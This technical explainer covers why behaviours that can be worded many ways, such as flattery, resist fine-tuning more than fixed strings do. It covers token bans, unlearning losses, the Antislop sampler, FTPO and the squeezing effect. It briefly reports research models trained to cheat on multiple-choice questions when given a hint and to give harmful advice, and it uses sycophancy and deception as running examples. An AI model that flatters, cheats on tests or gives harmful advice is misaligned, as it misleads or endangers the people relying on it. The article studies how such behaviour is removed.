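# Why behaviors that can be worded in many ways are harder to train away than fixed strings

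## Fixed strings, patterns and ways of training against them

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It picks up most of its habits from huge collections of human writing. Its developers then train it further, in a step called fine-tuning, partly to remove habits they dislike. This works well on some habits and badly on others, and the number of ways a habit can be worded seems to be one factor.

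If a developer wants a model to stop using the word "tapestry", a short program can check every output for it. There is no dispute about whether the word occurred, and training can make it rare. Flattery is harder to detect because there is no list of words to scan for. "What a brilliant plan!" is flattery, but so is a sober three-paragraph review that omits the plan's fatal flaw. A model that has learned to avoid the first can still write the second.

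"Tapestry" is a fixed string, an exact sequence of characters or tokens that a program can find by matching. Flattery is a pattern, a behavior defined by its meaning, function or structure, so many different strings can express it. Each wording of a pattern is called a realization of that pattern.

### From a word to a behavior

Most real targets lie somewhere between a single word and a broad behavior. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a study of the stock phrases that mark machine-written prose, gives examples from the simple end: the word "tapestry", the phrase "voice barely above a whisper" and the sentence template "It's not X, it's Y". The word and the phrase are fixed strings, while the template is a simple pattern. A regular expression (a search formula with blanks in it) catches the template's standard form but misses a variant such as "X? No. Y."

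A fact can be worded in many ways. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the example of Stephen King's birth in 1947, which a model can give as a plain statement, an answer to a question or any number of paraphrases. These all share one piece of content that a reader can check for. Flattery has no such shared content, since praise for a poem and praise for a tax plan have no claim in common. Whether a sentence is flattery also depends on what it praises. "This is excellent work" is flattery if the essay is bad but a fair verdict if it is good. Deception is even harder to identify, because "All the tests pass" may be true, mistaken or a lie, and telling which requires knowing the situation and what information the model had.

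Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, supply the arithmetic that connects strings to meanings. A model assigns probabilities to strings. The probability that it expresses a given meaning is the sum over all the strings that carry that meaning:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ is a sentence and $c$ is the set of sentences that mean the same thing. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, so the meaning "Paris" has probability 0.9. If a penalty removed the string "Paris" completely and left the other two answers in their old ratio, "It's Paris" would rise to 0.8 and "London" to 0.2. The probability of the meaning "Paris" would fall only from 0.9 to 0.8.

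The same sum works for flattery if $c$ becomes the set of replies that would count as flattery in answer to $x$. Kuhn and colleagues' test for shared meaning, that each sentence implies the other, would be much too strict here. The set is enormous, since a ten-word compliment with only five acceptable choices for each word already has almost ten million versions.

That number may overstate the problem, because the wordings are not equally likely. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that correct answers to the same question can differ vastly in probability. For example, "United States" is a far more likely string than "U.S. of A." If a handful of stock compliments carried nearly all of the probability of flattery, penalizing them would nearly eliminate it. So we need to know how a pattern's probability is spread across its wordings, and counting them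 tells us little about that.

### How a model assigns probability to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Even a fixed string of characters can be split into tokens in more than one way. Ye and colleagues note that the word "tokens" can be a single token or the sequence "to", "k", "ens", and that a model processes the two as entirely different inputs. Banning a token can also block more than the developer intended. In an example from Paech and colleagues, "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", so a developer who blocks the first token also blocks every other word that begins with it.

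At each step the network computes a number $z_v$, the logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

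$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so training can suppress a fixed string by making any one of its tokens very unlikely. A pattern can be expressed by many different strings, and suppressing one of them still leaves the model able to produce the others.

A drawback of the softmax is that lowering one token's probability raises the probabilities of other tokens, because they must all sum to one. Suppose that after the words "a rich" a model gives "tapestry" probability 0.6, "mosaic" 0.3 and "history" 0.1. If training lowers the logit of "tapestry" until its term $e^{z}$ is a tenth of what it was, and the other logits stay the same, the probabilities become about 0.13 for "tapestry", 0.65 for "mosaic" and 0.22 for "history", so the model now usually writes "mosaic"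 instead.

This calculation assumes that each logit can be changed separately, but training changes the network's weights, which all strings share. A penalty on "tapestry" may therefore make "mosaic" less likely too, or it may not. Any such effect on wordings that weren't targeted is called carry-over, and much of the disagreement about patterns is about how large it is.

### Four penalties

Here, a penalty means any training signal that lowers the probability of an output. Four kinds account for most of the relevant research. They differ in their formulas and, more importantly, in what they target.

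Gradient ascent is the bluntest. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so as to raise the probability of example texts, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards. It is the standard starting point for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge or behavior from a finished model. In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the training minimizes

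$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the average runs over a "forget set" of prompts $x$ with given texts $y$. The target is thus a text that somebody has already written down. At a single position, the formula pushes the target token's logit down with strength $1 - \pi(y)$ and pushes every other token's logit up with strength equal to that token's current probability. Likely alternatives get the biggest lift, which is the root of the squeezing effect, the movement of probability from a penalized output to outputs the model already found likely. The downward push also never fades. It is strongest when the target has almost vanished, and the loss has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues blame this for the way prolonged gradient ascent can wreck a model until it writes gibberish.

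Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It keeps the same kind of target, a given text, and compares the current model with a frozen copy from before the unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how quickly the penalty weakens as the text becomes less likely. NPO multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the weight drops to about 0.18 when the text is ten times less likely than at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

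Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a pair of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. Write $d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the change in a response's log-probability since training began, which is positive if the response has become more likely. The loss in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) then comes to

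$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d(y_w) - d(y_l))\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the preferred response and lowers the dispreferred one, and it does so most strongly on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The pairs usually come from a fixed collection: an earlier version of the model wrote the responses, and people marked which one they liked better. When researchers use DPO for unlearning, Ye and colleagues explain, the preferred response is a refusal such as "I don't know" and the dispreferred one is the model's original answer. Only the gap between the two responses enters the loss, so the loss can improve even while both become less likely.

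Reinforcement learning with a negative reward starts from no prepared text at all. The model writes a response, something scores it, and training makes that response more or less likely according to the score. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analyze the simplest version, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem and awards +1 or −1. For a token $y$ in a response that scored −1, the logits move in proportion to

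$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi(y)\,(1 - \pi(y)) & \text{if } v = y \\ \;\;\;\pi(v)\,\pi(y) & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

This is the gradient ascent push with an extra factor $\pi(y)$, so it weakens as the token becomes rare. It also stops once the model no longer produces the bad response, because there is then nothing to penalize. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the spread of the scores. A response can therefore be penalized just for scoring below the group's average. If every response in the group is equally flattering and gets the same score, none is penalized.

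Checking a sum is easy to automate. For behaviors that no program can match, a judge, either a person or another model, has to read the response and score it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of score. It scores cheating on multiple-choice questions with a simple check of the chosen option, and harmful advice with a judge's rating.

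*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two properties that help to sort these methods. One is a "negative gradient", which directly pushes down the probability of particular responses. All four penalties have it, but plain fine-tuning on good examples doesn't, and makes unwanted text less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. The other is on-policy sampling, which means training on texts generated by the current model. Reinforcement learning does this by design, while gradient ascent, NPO and DPO in their usual form use texts collected beforehand.

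The second property hardly matters for a fixed string, because the listed text is the whole target, but it matters a great deal for a pattern. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the aim of unlearning as low probability for both the listed responses and their rephrasings. The gradient ascent formula contains only the listed responses, so it affects rephrasings only through carry-over. Sampling narrows this gap, because a rephrasing that the model has drifted towards will turn up in later samples and can be penalized there if the judge recognizes it.

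### Many wordings and many occasions

A behavior can vary both in its outputs and in the inputs that prompt it. Flattery, for example, can be worded in many ways, and a user can prompt it by showing the model a poem, a business plan or a political opinion. Holtzman and colleagues study the forms an answer can take and treat a model's sensitivity to the phrasing of the question as a separate matter.

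Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) express the distinction as two equations in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, though for another purpose. They study measures of a model's confidence, $\hat{c}(x, y)$, in an answer $y$ to a question $x$. A sound measure should stay the same when the question is reworded as $x'$, so that $\hat{c}(x, y) = \hat{c}(x', y)$, and when the answer is reworded as $y'$, so that $\hat{c}(x, y) = \hat{c}(x, y')$. A measure can satisfy one equation but not the other. Likewise, suppression of a behavior can hold when the prompt is reworded but fail when the behavior itself is worded differently, or the reverse.

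Prompts and outputs can vary independently. Paech and colleagues found that some models often name fictional characters "Elara", a single string that many kinds of story prompts bring out. Conversely, a model shown the same bad poem a thousand times could give a thousand differently worded compliments. Tests on facts often mix the two kinds of variety. Asking for Stephen King's birth year in a fill-in-the-blank sentence changes the input but not the answer, 1947. Asking in multiple-choice form changes both, because the right answer is now a letter such as "A".

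Evidence is hard to interpret when behaviors differ both in how many kinds of prompt trigger them and in how many ways they can be worded. He et al. train two kinds of model to misbehave. One cheats on multiple-choice questions, but only when the prompt contains a planted hint, such as a remark that a senior MIT researcher has endorsed option E. The other, trained on insecure code, gives harmful answers to all sorts of open-ended prompts, and may suggest expired medications to a user who complains of boredom. They describe this as a contrast between narrow and broad triggers, which concerns inputs, but the outputs differ too. Cheating ends in a one-letter answer, while harmful advice can take any wording. If the second model were harder to correct, that alone would not show whether the variety of triggers or the variety of wordings was responsible. Flattery and deception raise the same difficulty,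 since both can occur in many situations and be worded in many ways.

### Three meanings of "harder"

Researchers also use "harder to remove" for at least three different things.

"Harder to train away" can mean that removal takes more training. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses this sense of difficulty for examples that a model has strongly memorized, which may need more unlearning steps. The extra steps can damage performance on everything the model should keep. The measure of difficulty is the number of steps until the target is gone.

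Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, keep the unlearning procedure the same and look at what remains. They class an example as hard if the model still predicts it well after unlearning, and easy if it no longer does. Such comparisons are fair only at equal effort, so He and colleagues match the number of prompts and weight updates across the methods they compare. What remains of a fixed string can be measured by counting matches, whereas for a pattern it is an estimate that depends on the judge.

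In the last sense, a behavior is hard to train away if it comes back after being removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to fine-tune the unlearned model again and see whether the removed material resurfaces, even when the new data contain none of it. Resistance to this is called durability. He et al. test it with further training on the data that originally produced the misbehavior and, separately, on ordinary reasoning exercises.

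A behavior may well be easy to remove from a model's outputs but hard to remove from its internal machinery. Training might silence the behavior within a few steps, so that no test of the outputs detects it, and still leave the machinery that produced it intact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, therefore take two separate measurements on small models that have learned an artificial grammar. They track how often a model still uses grammar rules that are missing from its fine-tuning data, and whether it still represents those rules internally as equivalent to the ones it kept. Most tests of a suppressed word or behavior record only the first measurement, and a fall in it doesn't show whether the internal representations have changed.

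## Suppressing a fixed word or phrase

Developers can nearly eliminate a word or phrase that they can write down in advance. They can block it while the model writes, which leaves the weights unchanged, or train the model to avoid it.

### Banning tokens

The quickest method is to change the logits by hand. For example, OpenAI gives developers a setting called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token they choose. A bias of $b$ multiplies the token's term in the softmax by $e^b$, so a bias of −100 makes that term about $10^{43}$ times smaller. In one example OpenAI reports, a developer banned "time" and asked a model to complete "Once upon a". The model continued with "midnight dreary", from the first line of Poe's "The Raven".

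A developer who wants to suppress the word "time" has to ban two tokens, because "time" with a space in front of it is a separate token from "time" without one. The word can still appear with a capital letter or as a sequence of smaller tokens.

A token ban can also block too much. For example, "catatonic" is split into the tokens "cat" and "atonic", and banning "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. Banning "atonic" instead would spare those words, but the model would already have written "cat" and would have to finish the word some other way.

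This damage grows with the list. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models play Taboo in Italian, where a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on a card. One of their methods bans every token that shares a beginning with the stem of a forbidden word. For a card that forbids the phrase "per la miseria" ("what a misery"), it banned 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles, because so many other words begin with "per" or "la". It banned an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145.

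Paech and colleagues tried token bans with much longer lists of overused words and phrases. With 8,000 items on the list, a model's stories scored 28 out of 100 for writing quality, down from about 68 with no ban. The stories were repetitive, misspelled and often incoherent. In the final version of their paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, they call token banning unusable at 2,000 items.

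### Unlikelihood training

An early way to train a model against particular tokens came from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. At each step $t$ they choose a set $\mathcal{C}^t$ of unwanted tokens, which they call negative candidates, and add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

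The first term is the ordinary training loss, and minimizing it raises the probability of the correct next token $x_t$. The second term is the unlikelihood loss, weighted by $\alpha$. It is large when an unwanted token is likely and falls to zero as that token's probability does.

With a single unwanted token, the unlikelihood penalty pushes that token's logit down in proportion to its current probability. If $\alpha$ is 1, a token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.9, and a token with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.01. The push therefore weakens as the token becomes less likely, whereas with gradient ascent it gets stronger.

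Welleck and colleagues used the method to reduce repetition rather than to suppress a list of banned words. Language models of the time often repeated themselves, and in one example a model listed languages until it was writing only "Portuguese, Portuguese, Portuguese". The simpler version of the training penalizes every token that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next one. In a second version, the model writes a continuation of a text, and the loss penalizes any token that belongs to a repeated sequence.

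When the model always chose its most likely next word, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats. The simpler version of the training reduced this to 28.3%. Another 1,500 updates that included penalties on the model's own writing reduced it to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text, and the model still predicted real text almost as well as before. No list could cover every possible repetition, because any words can be repeated. But a program can find every repetition by matching, even when training changes which words the model repeats.

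### The Antislop sampler

Paech and colleagues avoid the "catatonic" problem by waiting until the whole banned string has appeared. Their Antislop sampler runs alongside the model and records every token the model writes, along with the alternatives at each step. When the model completes a banned word or phrase, the sampler goes back to the token where the string began, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The model then continues from the new token. The sampler can also search for regular expressions, including some that match "not X, but Y".

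A setting called ban strength, $s$, controls how far the probability falls:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

At $s = 0$ the string is allowed, and at $s = 1$ its first token becomes ten billion times less likely, which in practice rules the string out. Values in between give what Paech and colleagues call a soft ban. The soft ban depends on a filter called min-p, which keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

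In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay about weaving tapestries, with "tapestry" on the ban list, a ban strength of 0.2 and a min-p fraction of 0.1. The model begins "The art of Tapestry", and the sampler goes back to the position where "Tapestry" appeared. There, "Tapestry" had probability 0.99 and the next best token, "Mural", had 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to $0.99 \times 10^{-2} = 0.0099$. "Mural" is now about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", but min-p requires at least a tenth, so the filter still removes it. "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, so the sampler accepts it and stops flagging it at that position.

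The same settings remove the word when the model has a good alternative. In the earlier example of "a rich", where "tapestry" has a probability of 0.6 and "mosaic" has 0.3, the soft ban cuts "tapestry" to 0.006. That is a fiftieth of the probability of "mosaic", so min-p discards "tapestry". In the essay on weaving, a ban strength of about 0.23 would have been enough to make "Mural" a candidate again.

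Paech and colleagues tested whether a soft ban leaves a phrase available when a user needs it by asking for stories that contained a banned phrase exactly three times. At a ban strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned items from ordinary stories but still allowed phrases that users explicitly requested.

This method slows generation because, with a long list, the sampler may go back hundreds of times in one text, and each time the model has to rewrite everything after the banned string. The number of tokens produced per second fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 items and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, partly because few users would need such long lists.

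### Final Token Preference Optimization

To avoid this extra work on every text, the developer can train the ban into the model's weights. Each time the sampler goes back, it finds a place where the model was about to write something unwanted, along with some acceptable alternatives. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), the training method in the Antislop paper, uses these as training examples. In one example, a story breaks off at "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

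The loss has three terms. Write $z_c$ for the logit of a chosen token, $z_r$ for the logit of the rejected token and $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$ for the gap between them. The preference term is a weighted average over the set $C$ of chosen tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m - \Delta_c}{m}\right)\right)$$

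Training raises the chosen tokens relative to the rejected one until they lead by a margin $m$. The weight $w_c$ is 1 while a chosen token is less likely than the rejected one, shrinks once it becomes more likely, and reaches 0 at the margin. The default margin is 2, so training stops raising a chosen token once it is about seven times as likely as the rejected one.

The other two terms keep the model close to its original state, which supplies the reference logits $z^{\text{ref}}$:

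$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} \max\left(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\; 0\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{j \in N} \left(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

Here $T$ contains the chosen and rejected tokens, and $N$ contains the rest of the vocabulary. Tokens in $T$ can move by up to $\tau$ without penalty, because training has to move them. The loss penalizes any movement of tokens in $N$. The total loss is the sum of the three terms, with the last two each weighted by a coefficient.

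Both of these terms compare logits rather than probabilities, which avoids pushing on the logits of unrelated tokens. Lowering the probability of "Elara" raises the probabilities of all other tokens, so a penalty on changes in probability would push on thousands of unrelated logits to compensate.

DPO can train on the same kind of example, but it uses only one chosen token at a time. It also never switches off, so the gap between the chosen and rejected tokens keeps growing as training continues. Raising $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the original but also weakens the suppression. On a list of 1,000 banned items, DPO with $\beta = 1$ lost less than 1% of writing quality but removed only 74.7% of the items. FTPO removed 94.4% with a similarly small loss.

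Without its safeguards, FTPO damages the model's writing. Paech and colleagues trained one model with the margin set so high that it never took effect. The model avoided 98% of the banned items, but its writing score fell from 68 to 20 and it began repeating single words. When they instead removed the term that restrains the chosen and rejected tokens, the score fell to 40. Making that term eight times stronger protected the writing but reduced suppression to 56%.

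### Results with long ban lists

The main experiments used Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google. Paech and colleagues had it write 2,000 pieces of fiction from prompts posted on Reddit and compared its word frequencies with those of human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in the model's fiction as in the human texts. They put the most overused words and phrases on the ban lists. The 2,000-item list contains 1,000 single words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences.

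They then measured how much less often the listed items appeared in 1,000 new stories. GPT-5 scored the writing quality. To measure lexical diversity, they combined several counts of the different words and phrases in the stories and scaled the result so that the original model scored 100.

| Method and list size | Reduction in listed items | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
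| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 101.1 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 97.7 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 91.0 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 81.9 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 73.9 |

When set to ban outright, the sampler removed 100% of the listed items, and its writing scored slightly higher than the original model's. FTPO suppressed less, and its rate fell from 92% to 83% as the list grew, possibly because a longer list includes rarer items, each of which supplies fewer training examples. With 8,000 items, FTPO suppressed hardly more than DPO but did much less damage. In a separate test on stories of about 30,000 tokens, the original model scored 51.3, FTPO with 8,000 items scored 52.3, and DPO scored 26.9.

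Results varied on other models. On Mistral-Small-3.2, with a list of 1,000 items, FTPO removed 89% and the writing improved slightly. On Llama-3.3-70B, it removed only 66%. Normal FTPO training made that model repeat itself in long stories, so Paech and colleagues trained only the layer that computes the logits, which protected the writing but weakened the suppression. Even a fixed string can therefore be hard to train away if training easily damages the model's writing, although the sampler can still block the string without changing the model.

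### Related forms and substitutes

In these experiments, "suppressed" means that the listed items became rarer. The matching works on whole words, so a ban on "flicker" has no effect on "flickered" or "flickering", and a developer who wants to suppress all three has to list each one. All three are among the most overused words in more than 90% of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues profiled. Phrase matching is looser because it ignores small common words, so the single item "voice barely whisper" covers both "voice barely above a whisper" and "voice was barely a whisper".

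Paech and colleagues don't count what the models wrote in place of the banned words and phrases. If a model replaced "Elara" with "Isolde" in every story, its suppression score for "Elara" would still be perfect. Their diversity measure provides some indirect evidence against this kind of substitution, because it would probably fall if one new favorite replaced many old ones, and under FTPO it stayed between 95 and 102. They also drew up a new list of overused words and phrases for a model trained with FTPO and found that its profile was closer to those of human authors than any other model's was. This is better evidence, since the new list would include any new clichés. But it compares whole profiles, so it doesn't show what replaced any particular banned item.

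The method's software can run in several rounds. According to a comment in its settings, later rounds catch overused phrases that emerge once the first set is gone. But the published settings for the 2,000-item list add no new items in later rounds.

A later use of FTPO shows substitutes more directly. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company report from July 2026, applies the method to small reasoning models that get stuck repeating a passage until they reach their length limit. The rejected token is the one that starts the first repeat, often an ordinary word such as "So" or "Wait". After training, the share of answers with such loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in one model and from 22.9% to 1% in another. These figures include loops started by substitute tokens, because the detector counts every loop. After one round of training, different tokens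 could begin to trigger loops elsewhere, and further rounds found and penalized those as well. This was possible because a program can recognize any loop, including one that starts with a token nobody had listed.

A model has less freedom to say something else when it is translating. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) studied systems that translate from English into Czech, where most words have many endings. They translated each sentence once and then forbade every word in the result that didn't appear in a human translation. Their most effective method on this task trained the system to read a list of forbidden words along with the sentence and avoid them.

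The system avoided 91% of the forbidden words in their exact form. But when Jon and colleagues reduced every word to its dictionary form, they found that another 25% of the forbidden words had appeared as variants. In one sentence with eight forbidden words, four appeared with a different ending, and "diskusi" ("discussion") appeared as "diskuzi", an alternative spelling. In another sentence, an added quotation mark changed how a word split into tokens, so the ban no longer matched it.

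Jon and colleagues tried to close this gap by listing word stems instead of full words. The share of forbidden words that appeared only in a different form fell from 25% to 17%. But the share that appeared unchanged rose from 9% to 22%, so more forbidden words appeared in total, and the translations scored lower for quality. These systems are small and old by current standards, and a translator that has to express "discussion" has few other options, while a novelist who may not use the name "Elara" can pick any other name.

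The Taboo experiments of Candussio and colleagues test newer models under similar pressure, since the forbidden words are the obvious ones for describing the target. When Gemma-3-4B wasn't told the forbidden words, it used at least one of them in 52.1% of its descriptions. With an instruction to avoid the words and anything from the same root, this fell to 2.6%, and another 4.6% of descriptions contained only a related form. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did worse when it answered without reasoning first, using a forbidden word in 16% of descriptions and only a related form in 8.7%. With reasoning, the figures were 1% and 0.5%. Human players made similar mistakes when they described words spontaneously, avoiding the exact forbidden words in 97.4% of cases but both those words and their relatives in only 82.1%.

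Candussio and colleagues then used programs to enforce the rule. One version works much like the Antislop sampler, except that it compares the stem of each finished word with the stems of the forbidden words. It removed exact and related forms completely from Gemma's descriptions and almost completely from those of gpt-oss-20b. Another method pushed Gemma's internal activations away from directions associated with the forbidden words, but 31.4% of descriptions still contained a forbidden word. Blocking the string itself was far more reliable for this kind of target, which a program can list.

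The stem-matching program made it more common for descriptions to include the target word itself, which gives away the answer. The prompt never told the models to avoid that word. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used it in 4.1% of descriptions when it had no restrictions, 2.1% when it had instructions and 12.4% when the program blocked forbidden stems as the model wrote. Without reasoning, the figures were 12.9%, 3.1% and 17.5%. Presumably, once the program had ruled out the usual descriptive words, the answer was often the most likely word left. About 6% of the descriptions written under such bans also switched from Italian to another language.

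## Where probability goes when one wording is penalized

When a ban removes the name "Elara" from a story, its probability goes to "Nadia", "Freya" and other names. This is fine if the developer only wanted to get rid of "Elara". With flattery, some of the probability that a penalized compliment loses goes to other compliments, and how much depends largely on how likely they already were.

### Removing one wording

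Suppose that, for some prompt, a behavior has total probability $B$, summed over all its realizations, and a penalty removes one realization that had probability $p$. If all the other logits stay the same, the softmax divides each remaining probability by $1 - p$ to bring the total back to one. The behavior's new probability is

$$B' = \frac{B - p}{1 - p}$$

When a penalty removes one wording of a behavior entirely, the probabilities of the behavior's other wordings are scaled up so that all remaining outputs sum to 1. A fixed string has no other wordings, so the behavior's total probability $B$ equals the penalized wording's probability $p$, and the behavior's probability falls to zero.

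Suppose a user shows a model a mediocre poem, and the model has six possible replies, four flattering and two honest. The table gives the probability of each reply at the start, after removing the most likely compliment, and after one step of gradient ascent against that compliment.

| Reply | Start | First compliment removed | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First compliment | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 |
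| Second compliment | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Third compliment | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Fourth compliment | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| First honest reply | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Second honest reply | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| **All flattery** | **0.70** | **0.50** | **0.61** |

The first compliment makes up more than half of the flattery, yet removing it lowers the probability of flattery only from 0.70 to 0.50. Removing the second as well lowers it to 0.33, removing the third lowers it to 0.14, and it reaches zero only when all four are removed.

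If a behavior has total probability $B$ and one of its wordings has probability $p$, removing that wording lowers the total by $p(1 - B)/(1 - p)$, which shrinks as $B$ approaches one. If flattery had a total probability of 0.99 and its most common compliment had a probability of 0.40, removing that compliment would lower flattery only to about 0.98, because the honest replies would be too unlikely to pick up much of the freed probability. But if flattery had a total probability of 0.70 and one stock compliment accounted for 0.68 of it, removing that compliment would cut flattery to about 0.06, because a behavior that relies on one wording is almost a fixed string.

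This formula treats each reply as a single choice and holds the other logits fixed. Blocking a token during generation leaves the other logits unchanged, but training changes them too.

### One step of gradient ascent

Gradient ascent lowers $\log \pi(y)$, the log-probability of an unwanted output $y$. By the definition of the softmax, $\log \pi(y) = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The derivative with respect to the output's own logit $z_y$ is $1 - \pi(y)$, and with respect to any other logit $z_v$ it is $-\pi(v)$. Gradient ascent moves the logits in the opposite direction, so a step of size $\eta$ changes them by

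$$\Delta z_v = \begin{cases} -\eta\,(1 - \pi(y)) & \text{if } v = y \\ \;\;\;\eta\,\pi(v) & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its output's current probability. In the poem example, with a step size of 1, the first compliment's logit falls by 0.6, while the first honest reply's rises by 0.2 and the fourth compliment's by 0.05. After the softmax, the first compliment's probability drops from 0.40 to about 0.24, and that of flattery as a whole from 0.70 to about 0.61. The first honest reply becomes a third more likely, and the fourth compliment about 15% more likely.

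These differences build up over repeated steps. After eight steps that penalize the first compliment, the probability of flattery has fallen to about 0.11, and the probability of the first honest reply is about 0.86. The penalty worked well here because the most likely alternative happened to be honest.

Suppose instead that the reply with probability 0.20 had been a compliment and the one with 0.15 had been honest. The total probability of flattery then starts at 0.75 and falls to about 0.63 after three steps. By then the penalized compliment has a probability below 0.04, so further steps of gradient ascent can lower it only slightly. They mostly move probability from the rarer replies to the most likely one, which in this case is a compliment. After eight steps, the probability of flattery is about 0.90, higher than before training.

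### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this movement of probability the squeezing effect. They proved that, in a simple classifier with a softmax output, one step of gradient ascent makes the penalized output less likely and the most likely of the other outputs more likely, whatever the starting distribution.

A training step that penalizes one output multiplies each output's term $e^{z}$ by some factor. An output's probability rises exactly when its factor is above the probability-weighted average. The penalized output has the smallest factor, so its probability must fall. The most likely alternative has the largest, so its probability must rise. The probabilities of the other outputs can rise or fall.

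Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives an intuition for where the probability goes. An output becomes less likely if its own logit falls, or if another logit rises and enlarges the softmax's denominator. Because $e^z$ grows fastest where $z$ is largest, raising the top logit enlarges the denominator the most.

The effect of a penalty on the probabilities of other outputs depends on the starting distribution. When Ren and Sutherland penalized one of 50 roughly equally likely classes, its lost probability spread evenly over the other 49. But language models rarely have such flat distributions, since only a few tokens make sense at most points in a text. When one output is already much more likely than the rest, it can gain probability while all the others lose it.

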